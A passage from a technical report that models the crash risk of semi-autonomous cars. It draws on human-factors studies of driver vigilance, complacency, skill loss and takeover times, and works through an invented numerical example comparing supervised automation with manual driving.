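Gaze is also only a proxy for attention, which is the state the model describes. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews models of pilots and other operators, many of which treat vigilance, boredom, complacency and trust as hidden states. These states are hard to define precisely or measure directly, so a modeller has to infer them from behavior. A driver's mind may wander for much longer than their eyes do, so spells of 40 and 10 seconds could be realistic for attention even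 if they are far too long for glances.

### Decline during a drive

The two-state model treats the fortieth minute of a drive the same as the first. Bainbridge's half-hour limit reflects a fading of attention that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested for this effect in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* by having participants supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch the road for hazards. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed as the drive went on. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that drivers detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning.

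A 30% fall in detection can mean a far larger percentage rise in misses. Suppose a driver detects 95% of hazards at the start of a trip. After a 30% fall over 40 minutes, the driver detects 66.5% and misses 33.5%, nearly seven times the initial 5%. If detection declines linearly, the driver misses about 19% of hazards over a 40-minute trip but fewer than 9% over a ten-minute trip. Two groups of owners with the same car could therefore have quite different miss probabilities simply because one group makes longer trips.

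The decline can't stay linear, because detection would then reach zero after 133 minutes. The experiment lasted only 40 minutes, so the modeller has to guess where the decline levels off. The modeller also has to decide whether a rest stop, a busy junction or a takeover restores the driver's attention, and how fully.

The researchers' next study found a smaller fall, of up to 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019). Greenlee said in a Rice University statement (2019) that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that the research "clearly shows that is not happening". People driving by hand also become less vigilant, and the manual crash rate already includes this effect, so the model needs only the additional decline due to automation. The human-factors website Visual Expert cites a 2022 study by the same three researchers as evidence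 that the effects are larger in an automated car.

These experiments could overestimate or underestimate how well ordinary drivers detect hazards. To measure a detection rate within 40 minutes, researchers must present hazards far more often than the one critical failure per 200 hours in the running example, and frequent hazards probably help keep people alert. But missing a hazard in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants may pay less attention than they would on the road.

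The cause of the decline is also uncertain. Participants in the 2018 study rated monitoring as demanding and stressful, which suggests that the task wears people out. But Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload between Level 2 and manual driving. Automation reduced workload in some of the studies they reviewed and increased it in one. A curve fitted to time on task can describe the decline without identifying its cause, but it may not apply to a car that gives its driver more or less to do.

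### Complacency through habit

Attention can also decline over weeks and months as an owner learns that the car rarely fails. In this field, complacency means monitoring a system less because it has worked well so far.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to observe 20 volunteers for a month as they got used to cars with driving automation. Ten of them drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. The institute reported in 2020 that these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, after a month as at the start. Once used to it, they were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Ten drivers are too few to give a reliable rate, and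 someone with both hands in their lap may still be watching the road. But unlike a single simulator session, the study followed the same people over time in real traffic.

Older research on other kinds of automation had similar results. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments, mostly on tasks such as process control and air traffic control, that compared different degrees of automation, meaning how much of the task the machine did. With more automation, performance was better while the automation worked (a rank correlation of +0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse when it failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). People were also less aware of the situation (−0.29).

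The effect was much stronger in experiments where the automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. In those experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only a few measured this. A Level 2 car is well past that point, because it both chooses and carries out the steering and braking.

These correlations cannot provide a value for A. They show whether performance rose or fell with the degree of automation, but not by how much. Nearly all the participants were students, and a system that does more of a task does not necessarily do it more reliably. Jamieson and Skraaning later questioned whether such experiments can be used to predict performance in complex real-world systems. Vasta and Biondi have since provided more direct evidence that automation draws drivers' attention away from the road, but they compared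 automation with manual driving rather than a reliable system with an unreliable one.

A modeller who wants A to depend on experience therefore has to assume a learning rule. In one simple version, a new owner is as wary as if the car had already failed once in 1,000 miles. The owner then estimates the failure rate by adding this imaginary failure and its 1,000 miles to their own experience. After 9,000 failure-free miles, the estimate is one per 10,000 miles, the true rate in the running example. After 25,000 failure-free miles, it is one per 26,000, less than half the true rate. As calculated earlier, about 8% of owners would get that far without a critical failure.

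If the driver's attention follows the estimate, A falls gradually between failures and rises sharply after each one. The owners who have gone longest without a failure are then the least prepared for one, although their cars are no better than anyone else's. The rule is reasonable, but it leads some careful people to trust the car too much.

### Reduced care as a choice

Economists explain the same decline as a decision by the driver. Staying attentive is tiring and keeps the driver from doing something more enjoyable, so the driver weighs these drawbacks against the crashes that attention would prevent. When the automation fails less often, attention prevents fewer crashes, so the driver has less reason to stay attentive.

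To put this in symbols, let x be the driver's level of care, which costs the driver kx per million miles, and let L be the driver's loss from a crash. Suppose that care reduces the miss probability according to q = e^(−x). The total cost to the driver per million miles is then

kx + λLe^(−x)

The cost is lowest when k = λLe^(−x), so q = k/(λL). In a made-up example with k/L = 5 and λ = 100, the driver chooses a level of care at which q is 5%. If the carmaker halves λ to 50, the driver takes less care and q rises to 10%, so the extra misses cancel the whole benefit of the better automation.

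The exact cancellation depends on the formula for q. If q = 1/(1 + x) instead, the best choice gives q = √(k/(λL)), and halving λ raises q by only 41%. Both formulas reasonably assume that more care brings diminishing returns, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth for supervising drivers. The economic argument therefore gives reason to expect q to rise as λ falls, but it doesn't establish by how much.

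Moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss, makes the problem worse. L includes only what the driver expects to lose, but insurers and other road users bear much of the cost of a crash. If they bear half, L is half the full cost, and in the exponential version the driver chooses a miss probability twice as high as a driver who bore the full cost would.

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) develops a fuller model of this kind, in which human drivers choose how much care to take, a manufacturer chooses how safe to make its autonomous cars, and a lawmaker sets the rules for dividing losses. In the paper's numerical examples, human drivers could become less careful when they thought the roads had become safer. But these drivers were in ordinary cars, sharing the road with fully autonomous ones.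 Di and colleagues left out Levels 2 and 3 because modelling them requires a deep understanding of how people interact with automation. Their result makes moral hazard plausible for a supervising driver but doesn't provide an estimate of its size.

Explanations based on habit and on choice both predict that drivers pay less attention to a more reliable car. If the inattention is a choice, a larger fine or a greater share of the losses should make drivers more attentive, but if it is a habit, they may not change until the car fails.

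### Eyes on the road but not ready to act

Any of these models can be badly wrong if the modeller estimates A from gaze alone, because A is the share of time the driver is both watching the road and ready to act. The test-track study by Victor and colleagues separated watching the road from being ready to act.

The 106 participants were Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each supervised a car that drove almost faultlessly for 30 minutes while following another at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag, about 3 seconds before the participant's car would reach it. Participants could also have seen the object through a bend 14 seconds before reaching it.

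For the first 30 participants, whose glances appear above, the car braked by itself. Only one of them steered before it braked, and one was asleep. The other 76 had to prevent the collision themselves. Victor and colleagues gave this group instructions explaining their responsibility to supervise, and reminders whenever they looked away for too long. Sixty also had training about a week beforehand on the system's limits, including its inability to detect objects on the road. Half of these 60 also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

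| Preparation | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| All drivers who had to act | 76 | 21 (28%) |

*Results from the test-track experiments of Victor and colleagues.*

According to Victor and colleagues, all 21 drivers who crashed had their eyes on the object when they hit it. In the first row of the table, the five who crashed looked straight ahead for all of the last 5 seconds. The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance, so neither the training nor holding the wheel had a detectable effect.

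These drivers seem to have crashed mainly because they expected the car to deal with the object. Many said that they had trusted it or had realised too late that they needed to act. On a seven-point scale, the 21 drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the 55 who did not. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their own inaction. An earlier scare did not prevent all the crashes either. Fifteen minutes before meeting the garbage bag, the car had drifted into the next lane with each of the 16 drivers in the first row. Six did nothing about it, and five of the 16 then hit the bag.

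Gaze still helps predict whether a driver will crash. Among the trained drivers, 38% of those who crashed had looked away at some point in the final 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. However, watching the road doesn't ensure that a driver will act.

The 28% figure is not a general value for q(silent). With only 76 drivers, chance alone leaves a range of about 19% to 39%. The drivers knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and researchers sat in the car with them. Some participants thought that hitting the object would probably not be dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the first row said they had decided not to intervene. No group drove by hand, so the study did not measure how many people driving by hand would have hit the same object. Even so, the low end of the range is several times the 4% of silent failures that a driver in the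 running example can miss at break-even.

Gaze and readiness differ partly because gaze can overstate or understate a driver's attention. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) describes "looked but failed to see" errors, in which a driver looks towards an approaching motorcycle at a junction and pulls out in front of it. The paper also points out that people can detect some hazards in their peripheral vision.

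In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but drivers using it began to steer or brake later than manual drivers did, with less time left before a collision. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, found that the time people had spent looking away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard once it was in view. This does not necessarily contradict the concern about inattention, because participants only had to press a button when they saw a hazard. They did not have to decide whether the car would deal with it, which is what the drivers on the test track misjudged.

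A modeller can allow for this by splitting the attentive share into two factors:

A = g × r

Let g be the share of time the driver watches the road, and r the probability that a driver who is watching is also ready to act. Victor and colleagues measured the gaze of the 76 drivers 10 to 15 seconds before the object and found that their eyes were on the road 93% of the time, so g is 0.93. If all 21 crashes resulted from a lack of readiness, r is 0.72 and A is 0.93 × 0.72, or 0.67. Using gaze alone would give A = 0.93 and reduce the inattentive share from 33% to 7%. The true r may be higher than 0.72, since some of the 21 drivers who crashed may have been ready but too slow.

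The alternative is to keep A = g and raise q(attentive) to reflect the crashes among drivers who were watching. Either method works, but using both would count the same crashes twice. With either method, reminders that keep the driver's eyes on the road can raise g without raising r much. These reminders are part of the later question of driver monitoring.

### Loss of driving skill

A driver who is watching and ready may still crash through lack of practice, which the model represents as a higher q(attentive). If loss of skill doubled q(attentive) from 1% to 2% in the running example, q(silent) would rise only from 10.8% to 11.6%. Loss of skill would probably raise q(inattentive) too, because a driver who looks up late needs more skill to brake or steer clear of a crash, and q(silent) would then rise further.

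The best-known recent measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After the doctors got used to the AI, they found such a growth in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4% before. Bauer (2026) notes in *The Institutional Window* that other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused this fall and that the journal has published a correction.

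*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats the loss of skill as an investment problem for a firm. In its two-period model, a firm decides how actively to involve a worker in a task shared with an AI. Giving more involvement to a worker who performs worse than the AI lowers output now but preserves skill that the firm may need later if the AI fails. A car owner faces a similar choice, because letting the car do all the motorway driving is more comfortable now but may leave the owner less able to drive well later.

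Bauer provides a formula for the amount of practice needed. His model is about expert services such as radiology, auditing and software development, and not about driving either. A professional works through a share h of cases personally and only approves the AI's output in the rest. The smallest share that keeps the professional's skill constant is

h(min) = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how quickly people learn from failures, and γ is how quickly unused skill fades. The formula follows if skill grows in proportion to hφπ and fades in proportion to (1 − h)γ, because the two balance when h has this value. As π falls, h(min) rises towards 1. With values that Bauer chose to represent each occupation, a software developer whose AI fails in 30% of cases must do 75% of the work personally, and a radiologist whose AI fails in 10% must do 92%.

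This result agrees with Bainbridge's argument that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, but it depends on the assumption that people learn only from failures. For a car with one critical failure every 10,000 miles, the formula would require the owner to do almost all the driving by hand. That is implausible because ordinary manual driving maintains skill in steering, braking and judging distance even when nothing goes wrong. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, based his parameter values on published evidence about AI error rates, loss of skill and enforcement costs, and made no measurements of his own.

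A more suitable model for drivers would let q(attentive) depend on how many miles the owner has recently driven by hand, and would be run with different assumed rates of skill loss. It might also separate routine skills from emergency ones. Someone who drives manually in town every day will keep the routine skills, but neither manual nor automated driving gives much practice at swerving around an obstacle at 70 mph.

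Skill loss, unlike inattention, also makes an owner a worse driver when the automation is off, on the back roads and in the bad weather where it doesn't work. This affects the comparison with manual driving, because the automation partly causes the extra crashes on those trips, but the basic equation covers only miles driven with it on.

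## Setting the takeover delay

Attention and skill affect the crash rate largely by changing how soon the driver acts. The model therefore compares the takeover time T, the time the driver takes to act, with the time budget B, the time the situation allows. If T exceeds B, the takeover is late and the car crashes.

### Starting and stopping the clock

To take over, a driver has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Suppose a car requests a takeover because a stationary van is blocking its lane. The driver hears the chime and looks up, sees the van ahead and a motorcycle coming up in the next lane, chooses to brake rather than swerve, and presses the pedal. These stages can overlap, since the driver's hands may reach the wheel before the driver has seen the van. Adding up stage times from separate experiments could therefore overestimate the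 delay.

Researchers define takeover time differently. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, found that it is usually defined as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers consider manual driving to start when the driver is physically ready, such as with both hands on the wheel, and others when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. This report uses the second definition for T, as the review does. Experimenters usually detect this first input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its range.

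The measured takeover delay can double if timing stops when the driver first steers or uses a pedal, rather than when the driver switches to manual mode. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had 30 people watch videos in a simulated Level 3 car that was following another car at 80 km/h. When the car requested a takeover, participants pressed a button to switch to manual driving. They pressed it after 3.12 seconds on average, then took another 3.89 seconds on average to steer or use a pedal, and in one case 21.2 seconds. This second interval was shorter when the situation was more urgent, averaging 2.73 seconds when the car in front braked hard and 5.29 seconds when it kept its speed. The time to press the button hardly changed.

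For a silent failure, T starts when the failure starts, so it includes any time before the driver could notice something wrong. A car that drifts slowly out of its lane may look normal for a second or more. In some models of noticing, the driver adds up the visible error over time and reacts when the total reaches a threshold, so a small error takes longer to provoke a response than a large one.

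The time budget B ends at the last moment when the driver could still avoid a crash. Experimenters usually report a longer time, measured until the car would reach the obstacle at its present speed. A car braking from speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the driver must start braking at least v/2a seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at its original speed. At 120 km/h, with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 2.1 seconds. A reported budget of 7 seconds then gives a B of 4.9 seconds, or more if the next lane is free and the driver can swerve later than that.

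### Measured takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of takeover times. It covers 129 studies and 520 times, each the mean or median for a group of people in one experimental condition. Liang and colleagues, who draw on this work, report an average of 2.72 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave participants little reason to hurry. In another experiment, people took 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

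Zhang and colleagues found that people took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, or if there was no request. Age had no consistent effect. Another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, also lists the time budget, repeated exposure, silent failures and handheld tasks as significant influences on takeover time.

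Nearly all these results come from driving simulators, as *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track* (2021) notes. For comparison, Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the meta-analysis, and the individual manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

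The manufacturers' drivers were probably mostly test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, while many simulator participants were reading or using a phone when asked to take over. The gap therefore does not show that ordinary owners react faster on real roads than in simulators. The simulator times may be closer to those of an owner who has stopped paying attention.

### The slow tail

The model requires the probability that T exceeds B. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is well below a 7-second budget, but it gives little information about that probability. Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most people respond fairly quickly and a few take far longer. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation about the meta-analysis, warned that individual times could be much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers in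 the distribution.

A log-normal distribution is a simple way to represent this skew. It assumes that the logarithm of T follows the familiar bell curve. It has two parameters: the median of T, and σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, which determines how long the slow tail is. The probability of a late takeover is

P(T > B) = 1 − Φ(ln(B/median)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

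The running example uses σ = 0.5, with a median delay of 2.5 seconds for an attentive driver and 4 seconds for an inattentive one. It allows 7 seconds to take over for an announced failure and 5 for a silent one, because a car that detects a problem can often warn the driver in advance. For an attentive driver and an announced failure, ln(7/2.5) is 1.03, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2.06. About 2.0% of a bell curve lies more than 2.06 standard deviations above its mean, so this driver is late for about one announced failure in 50.

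| Type of failure | Time budget B | Attentive driver late | Inattentive driver late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 seconds | 2.0% | 13.2% |
| Silent | 5 seconds | 8.3% | 32.8% |

*Running example with invented numbers: σ = 0.5, median T = 2.5 seconds if attentive and 4 seconds if not.*

The second row replaces the miss probabilities of 1% and 50% used earlier to show the effect of the attentive share. The driver can miss 4% of silent failures at break-even, and even an attentive driver is now late for more than twice that share. The 4-second median already includes the time an inattentive driver takes to look up, so adding a separate delay for the rest of the lapse would count that time twice.

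The value σ = 0.5 is invented, but the data suggest it is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was 1.123 times the median in 14 studies that reported both. In a log-normal distribution this ratio is e^(σ²/2), which implies a σ of 0.48. They also found that the standard deviation rises closely with the mean, as it does in a log-normal distribution with constant σ. Liang and colleagues list 28 experimental conditions in which the standard deviation was between 26% and 61% of the mean, or a σ of about 0.26 to 0.56. The example's value is near the top of that range, but takeover times probably vary more among owners on real roads than among volunteers who all face the same scene.

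The chance of a late takeover is very sensitive to σ. If the median stays at 2.5 seconds and σ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean takeover time increases by only about 10%, from 2.7 to 3.0 seconds, but the chance of exceeding 7 seconds increases more than eightfold, from 0.5% to 4.3%. The shape of the distribution also matters. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the example's attentive driver would give a 0.3% chance of being late instead of 2.0%. Two models could therefore fit the average takeover time equally well but give very different crash rates.

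The log-normal distribution also implies that everyone takes over eventually. In the running example, only about 3 in 100,000 inattentive drivers would take longer than 30 seconds, yet one of the 30 drivers in the first group on Victor and colleagues' test track was asleep. Experiments may miss such cases, because someone who never takes over has no takeover time to report. A modeller can account for them by adding a separate probability, n, that the driver never responds. The chance of failing to act in time is then n + (1 − n)·P(T > B). If n were 1%, the attentive driver's chance of failing to act in time would rise from 2.0% to about 3%.

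### How long the budget should be

Experimenters have most often given distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that tested time budgets from 2 to 60 seconds and recommended between 5 and 15. On average, the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. This extra time allows for drivers who are slow to take over, and lets those who take over at an average speed understand the traffic and complete a manoeuvre.

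Drivers use some of any extra time they get. In a review that Zhang and colleagues cite, the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget, 2.05 with 4 seconds, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7. If a modeller measures T with one budget and keeps it fixed for others, the model will exaggerate both the benefit of a longer budget and the harm from a shorter one.

The running example has this defect because it uses the same medians for 5 and 7 seconds. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers averaged 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget and 2.10 seconds with a 5-second budget. If the attentive driver's median fell in the same proportion, to 1.8 seconds, the chance of being late for a silent failure would be about 2% instead of 8.3%. But the drivers in that experiment had a warning, and drivers cannot hurry in response to a failure they have not noticed. Whether hurrying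 or late noticing has the larger effect depends on how obvious the failure is.

Very long budgets may also do harm. Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. A driver who gets a request long before any danger is visible may think it is a false alarm and ignore it. One study judged a budget of 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

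The evidence that long budgets cause crashes is weak, however. Liang and colleagues drew the curve as a qualitative summary of the literature and did not fit it to data. Their measure of the outcome combines safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety itself to remain high beyond the peak. In another of the studies they reviewed, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. If early requests do lead some drivers to do nothing, the model can represent this by making n increase with B. (Liang and colleagues favour budgets that adapt to the driver, one of the possible remedies discussed later.)

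### Failures without a warning

Most takeover experiments include a request to take over, so they provide little information about silent failures. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, supervised a simulated car as it rounded a bend at about 18 mph. During each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error and the car drifted towards the edge of the road without warning. It would have left the road after 2.2 seconds in the most severe failure and 19.5 seconds in the mildest. Participants kept their hands loosely on the wheel and took over by pulling a paddle behind it.

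Each person completed 192 trials. In half of them, they also counted particular letters in a stream of sounds, which took mental effort but did not require them to look at anything. The car left the road in nine trials, or 0.25%, each time after the driver had taken over.

Mole and colleagues used these data to build a model of how much time drivers have left when they take over. Let F be the time between the start of the failure and the car leaving the road. With no listening task, the average time left was

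0.33 + 0.36F seconds

so the average takeover time was 0.64F − 0.33 seconds. That is about 1 second when F is 2 and 2.2 seconds when F is 4. Drivers responded later to milder failures but still had more time left. The standard deviation was about 8% of F. The listening task reduced the time left by about 0.1 seconds and probably made responses about 10% more variable.

Variation in the same driver's responses to similar failures accounted for 61% of the spread in the model's predictions, and differences between drivers accounted for 35%. Much of the risk therefore comes from the same driver reacting quickly on one occasion and slowly on another, so screening out slow drivers would remove only part of it.

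Mole and colleagues counted a takeover with less than 0.5 seconds left as leaving the road. When F was 2 seconds, the model predicted that drivers would leave the road in 1.3% of failures without the listening task and 4.4% with it. For failures that left more than 4 seconds, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.5%. For a driver with the average value of every coefficient, the equations give less than 0.1% at 2 seconds, so nearly all the predicted road exits come from drivers who are slower or less consistent than average.

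A small extra delay greatly changes the prediction. Mole and colleagues considered a car that stops steering in a bend and goes straight on, leaving its lane after 1.6 seconds on a typical rural bend at 60 mph or 2.7 seconds on a motorway bend at 70 mph. If drivers took 1 second longer than in the experiment, more than 75% of such failures would take the car out of its lane. They chose 1 second because the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues suggests that drivers are about that much slower in their first takeover.

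This extra second is realistic for an owner, who meets failures far less often than the participants did. The participants also had no traffic and few reasons to look away. Mole and colleagues regard their predictions as a lower limit on the real risk, although the simulator's lack of motion and engine sound may have slowed people's reactions. Leaving the lane also does not always cause a crash, so these percentages are not values of q.

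A test-track study by TU Dresden and DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection organisation, had much worse results. TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) describes how 36 people rode several uneventful laps in an automated car before it made a dangerous error without warning. In one scenario the car crossed the line at a stop sign, in another it drifted slowly into the opposite lane, and in a third it swerved suddenly to avoid a nonexistent obstacle. One group monitored the car, and the other did a visually demanding task on a tablet. A takeover counted as successful if the person took the correct action before the point of a possible collision.

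Across three scenarios, 24% to 61% of takeovers failed in the group that was monitoring, compared with 58% to 89% in the group with the tablet. In a fourth scenario, the car requested a takeover although nothing was wrong, and both groups took control successfully. DGUV, the German statutory accident insurance association, also reports that doing other tasks makes takeovers less safe, especially when the driver has to recognise the need to take over without a request.

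According to elektroniknet's *Highly automated driving*, the participants in the Dresden study were 19 to 48 years old and did not know its real purpose, so they had less reason to expect a failure than the Leeds volunteers did. But if the two groups were equal in size, each percentage is based on only about 18 people. Some participants may have seen little danger in crossing a stop line on a closed track.

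The two studies give failure rates from about 0.5% to 61% for drivers who are monitoring the car. The running example's 8.3% falls within this range but has no stronger support. The rate appears to depend mainly on how surprising and visible the car's failure is, so a modeller should use separate takeover-time distributions for different kinds of silent failure where the data allow.

### Crashes after a timely takeover

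A driver can take over in time and still crash by braking too gently, swerving into another car or losing control. In five of the nine drives that ended off the road in Mole and colleagues' experiment, the driver took over with more time left than in the successful takeover with the least time left. The listening task also made drivers' first steering correction about 12% smaller for the same amount of time left, so distraction can weaken a response as well as delay it.

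Recent experiments suggest that such crashes are common in difficult traffic. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested drivers aged 20 to 60 in a simulated Level 3 car. The drivers read a text for about 6 minutes while the car followed another at 110 km/h. The car in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead, and the automation requested a takeover. Two faster cars were approaching in the lane to the left.

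Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the two fast cars. Drivers who hit that car must have steered out of the obstacle's path, so a slow first response does not fully explain their crashes. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lanes after both cars had passed, and 22 merged between the two.

Schnebelen and colleagues also tested the participants' attention and thinking, and used the results to predict who would crash. Drivers with better memory for locations, better hand-eye coordination and a higher annual mileage were more likely to succeed. Surprisingly, drivers who were better at suppressing distractions and impulses were more likely to crash, perhaps because they had concentrated too hard on the text. Their model classified about 71% of drivers correctly, a modest improvement on the 56% achieved by predicting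 success for everybody. The differences on individual tests were too small to be reliable after correcting for the number of tests.

The 44% crash rate is not typical, because the researchers wanted similar numbers of drivers who crashed and drivers who didn't, so they adapted a scenario in which 59% of drivers had crashed before. They also excluded people for technical problems or improper manoeuvres, such as losing control or not responding to the takeover request, so the count may leave out some of the worst takeovers.

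Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the first few seconds after the takeover in another simulator study, *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*. They recorded 1,312 takeovers by 41 young drivers, who had 4 to 10 seconds' notice to avoid motorway roadworks at 100 km/h. They analysed a random sample of 200 takeovers that ended in a collision, about 57.3% of all such cases. This implies roughly 350 collisions, or more than a quarter of the takeovers.

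Sun and colleagues modelled a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to rapidly approaching objects, and acts after a delay. Their program continually adjusts these characteristics to match the real driver's behaviour, then simulates the next 3 seconds. It predicted 89.5% of the 200 collisions at least half a second in advance. A simpler method, which assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction, predicted only 22%. In most cases, then, the car was not yet on a steady course towards the collision, which resulted from something the driver or another road user did after the takeover. The test included only takeovers that ended in collisions, so it did not measure how often the program would give a false warning.

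To include these crashes, let u be the probability that a timely takeover still ends in a crash. The miss probability is then

q = P(T > B) + P(T ≤ B)·u

for each type of failure and each state of attention. A single value of u is only a rough approximation, because a driver who acts with 4 seconds left is much safer than one with half a second left. A better method is to divide timely takeovers into bands according to the time left, B − T, and give each band its own u.

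This example uses invented miss probabilities of 50% when less than 1 second is left, 10% for 1 to 2 seconds and 1% for more than 2 seconds. For an attentive driver and an announced failure, 2.0% of takeovers are late, 2.0% have less than 1 second left, 4.3% have 1 to 2 seconds and 91.7% have more. The overall miss probability is 2.0% + 0.5 × 2.0% + 0.1 × 4.3% + 0.01 × 91.7%, or about 4.3%.

| Type of failure | Driver | Late takeovers only | Including crashes after timely takeovers |
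|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Attentive | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| Announced | Inattentive | 13.2% | 18.9% |
| Silent | Attentive | 8.3% | 15.3% |
| Silent | Inattentive | 32.8% | 43.8% |

*Miss probabilities with the running example's takeover times and invented values of u.*

The extra term raises the miss probability by the largest proportion for attentive drivers, because they usually take over in time. In this example, it roughly doubles theirs.

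A modeller could estimate u from data by adapting the method that Peng and colleagues used for risky takeovers. They counted a takeover as high-risk if at any point the car came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the one in front at their current speeds. They fitted a logit model, in which the logarithm of the odds of a high-risk takeover is a weighted sum of the takeover's characteristics. A shorter interval between pressing the button and taking control reduced the risk, and so did choosing an appropriate response. The same kind of model would give u if it were fitted to crashes, but crashes are rare in most experiments, and nobody knows what share of high-risk takeovers would become crashes on the road.

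The modeller must also avoid counting the same crash twice. If the takeover time already accounts for drivers who watch an obstacle but never react, as some did on Victor and colleagues' test track, u should cover only drivers who do act. A clumsy response to a critical failure should be counted in u, not in s.

The running example keeps u and n at zero from here on, so that its result depends on fewer invented numbers. Like setting s to zero, this favours the automation.

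## Combining the parts and comparing with manual driving

The running example now has an invented value for every term in the model. With these values, the car's crash rate is more than four times that of manual driving, even though most owners would consider the car superb.

### The completed example

With an attentive share of A = 0.8 and the chances of a late takeover already calculated, the miss probability for announced failures is

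q(announced) = 0.8 × 2.0% + 0.2 × 13.2% = 4.2%

For silent failures, the same calculation gives

q(silent) = 0.8 × 8.3% + 0.2 × 32.8% = 13.2%

(This equals the inattentive driver's figure for announced failures only by coincidence.) The car announces half of its failures, since c = 0.5, so the overall miss probability is midway between 4.2% and 13.2%, or 8.7%. With λ = 100 and s = 0, the predicted crash rate is

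λq + s = 100 × 0.087 + 0 = 8.7 crashes per million miles

In the example, manual driving has 2 crashes per million miles. The driver of the semi-autonomous car catches 91 of every 100 critical failures but would need to catch 98 to match that crash rate.

| Type of failure | Driver | Failures per million miles | Late takeovers | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | Attentive | 40 | 2.0% | 0.8 |
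| Announced | Inattentive | 10 | 13.2% | 1.3 |
| Silent | Attentive | 40 | 8.3% | 3.3 |
| Silent | Inattentive | 10 | 32.8% | 3.3 |
| All | | 100 | 8.7% | 8.7 |

*The completed running example. All numbers are invented.*

Silent failures cause about three-quarters of these crashes. Almost half of the crashes happen to attentive drivers, who are late less often but face four times as many failures. The table assumes that failures are no more likely when the driver is inattentive. If the two tend to coincide, as in the earlier example of rain and glare, the true rate is higher.

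The result leaves out several kinds of crash. Including crashes after a timely takeover, with the invented probabilities given earlier, would raise q from 8.7% to 14.1% and give the car about 14 crashes per million miles. The other omitted crashes would raise the total further. The factor of four is not a forecast for any real car, because it is proportional to λ, which is invented.

The comparison also depends on who is driving. WhichCar's *Self driving cars will still crash with humans behind the wheel* describes an OECD study, according to which automation should reduce road casualties overall, but "average" drivers who avoid risky behaviour might have more crashes in some circumstances, particularly if they must take over in an emergency. The study also reported that a lack of data made the benefits hard to judge.

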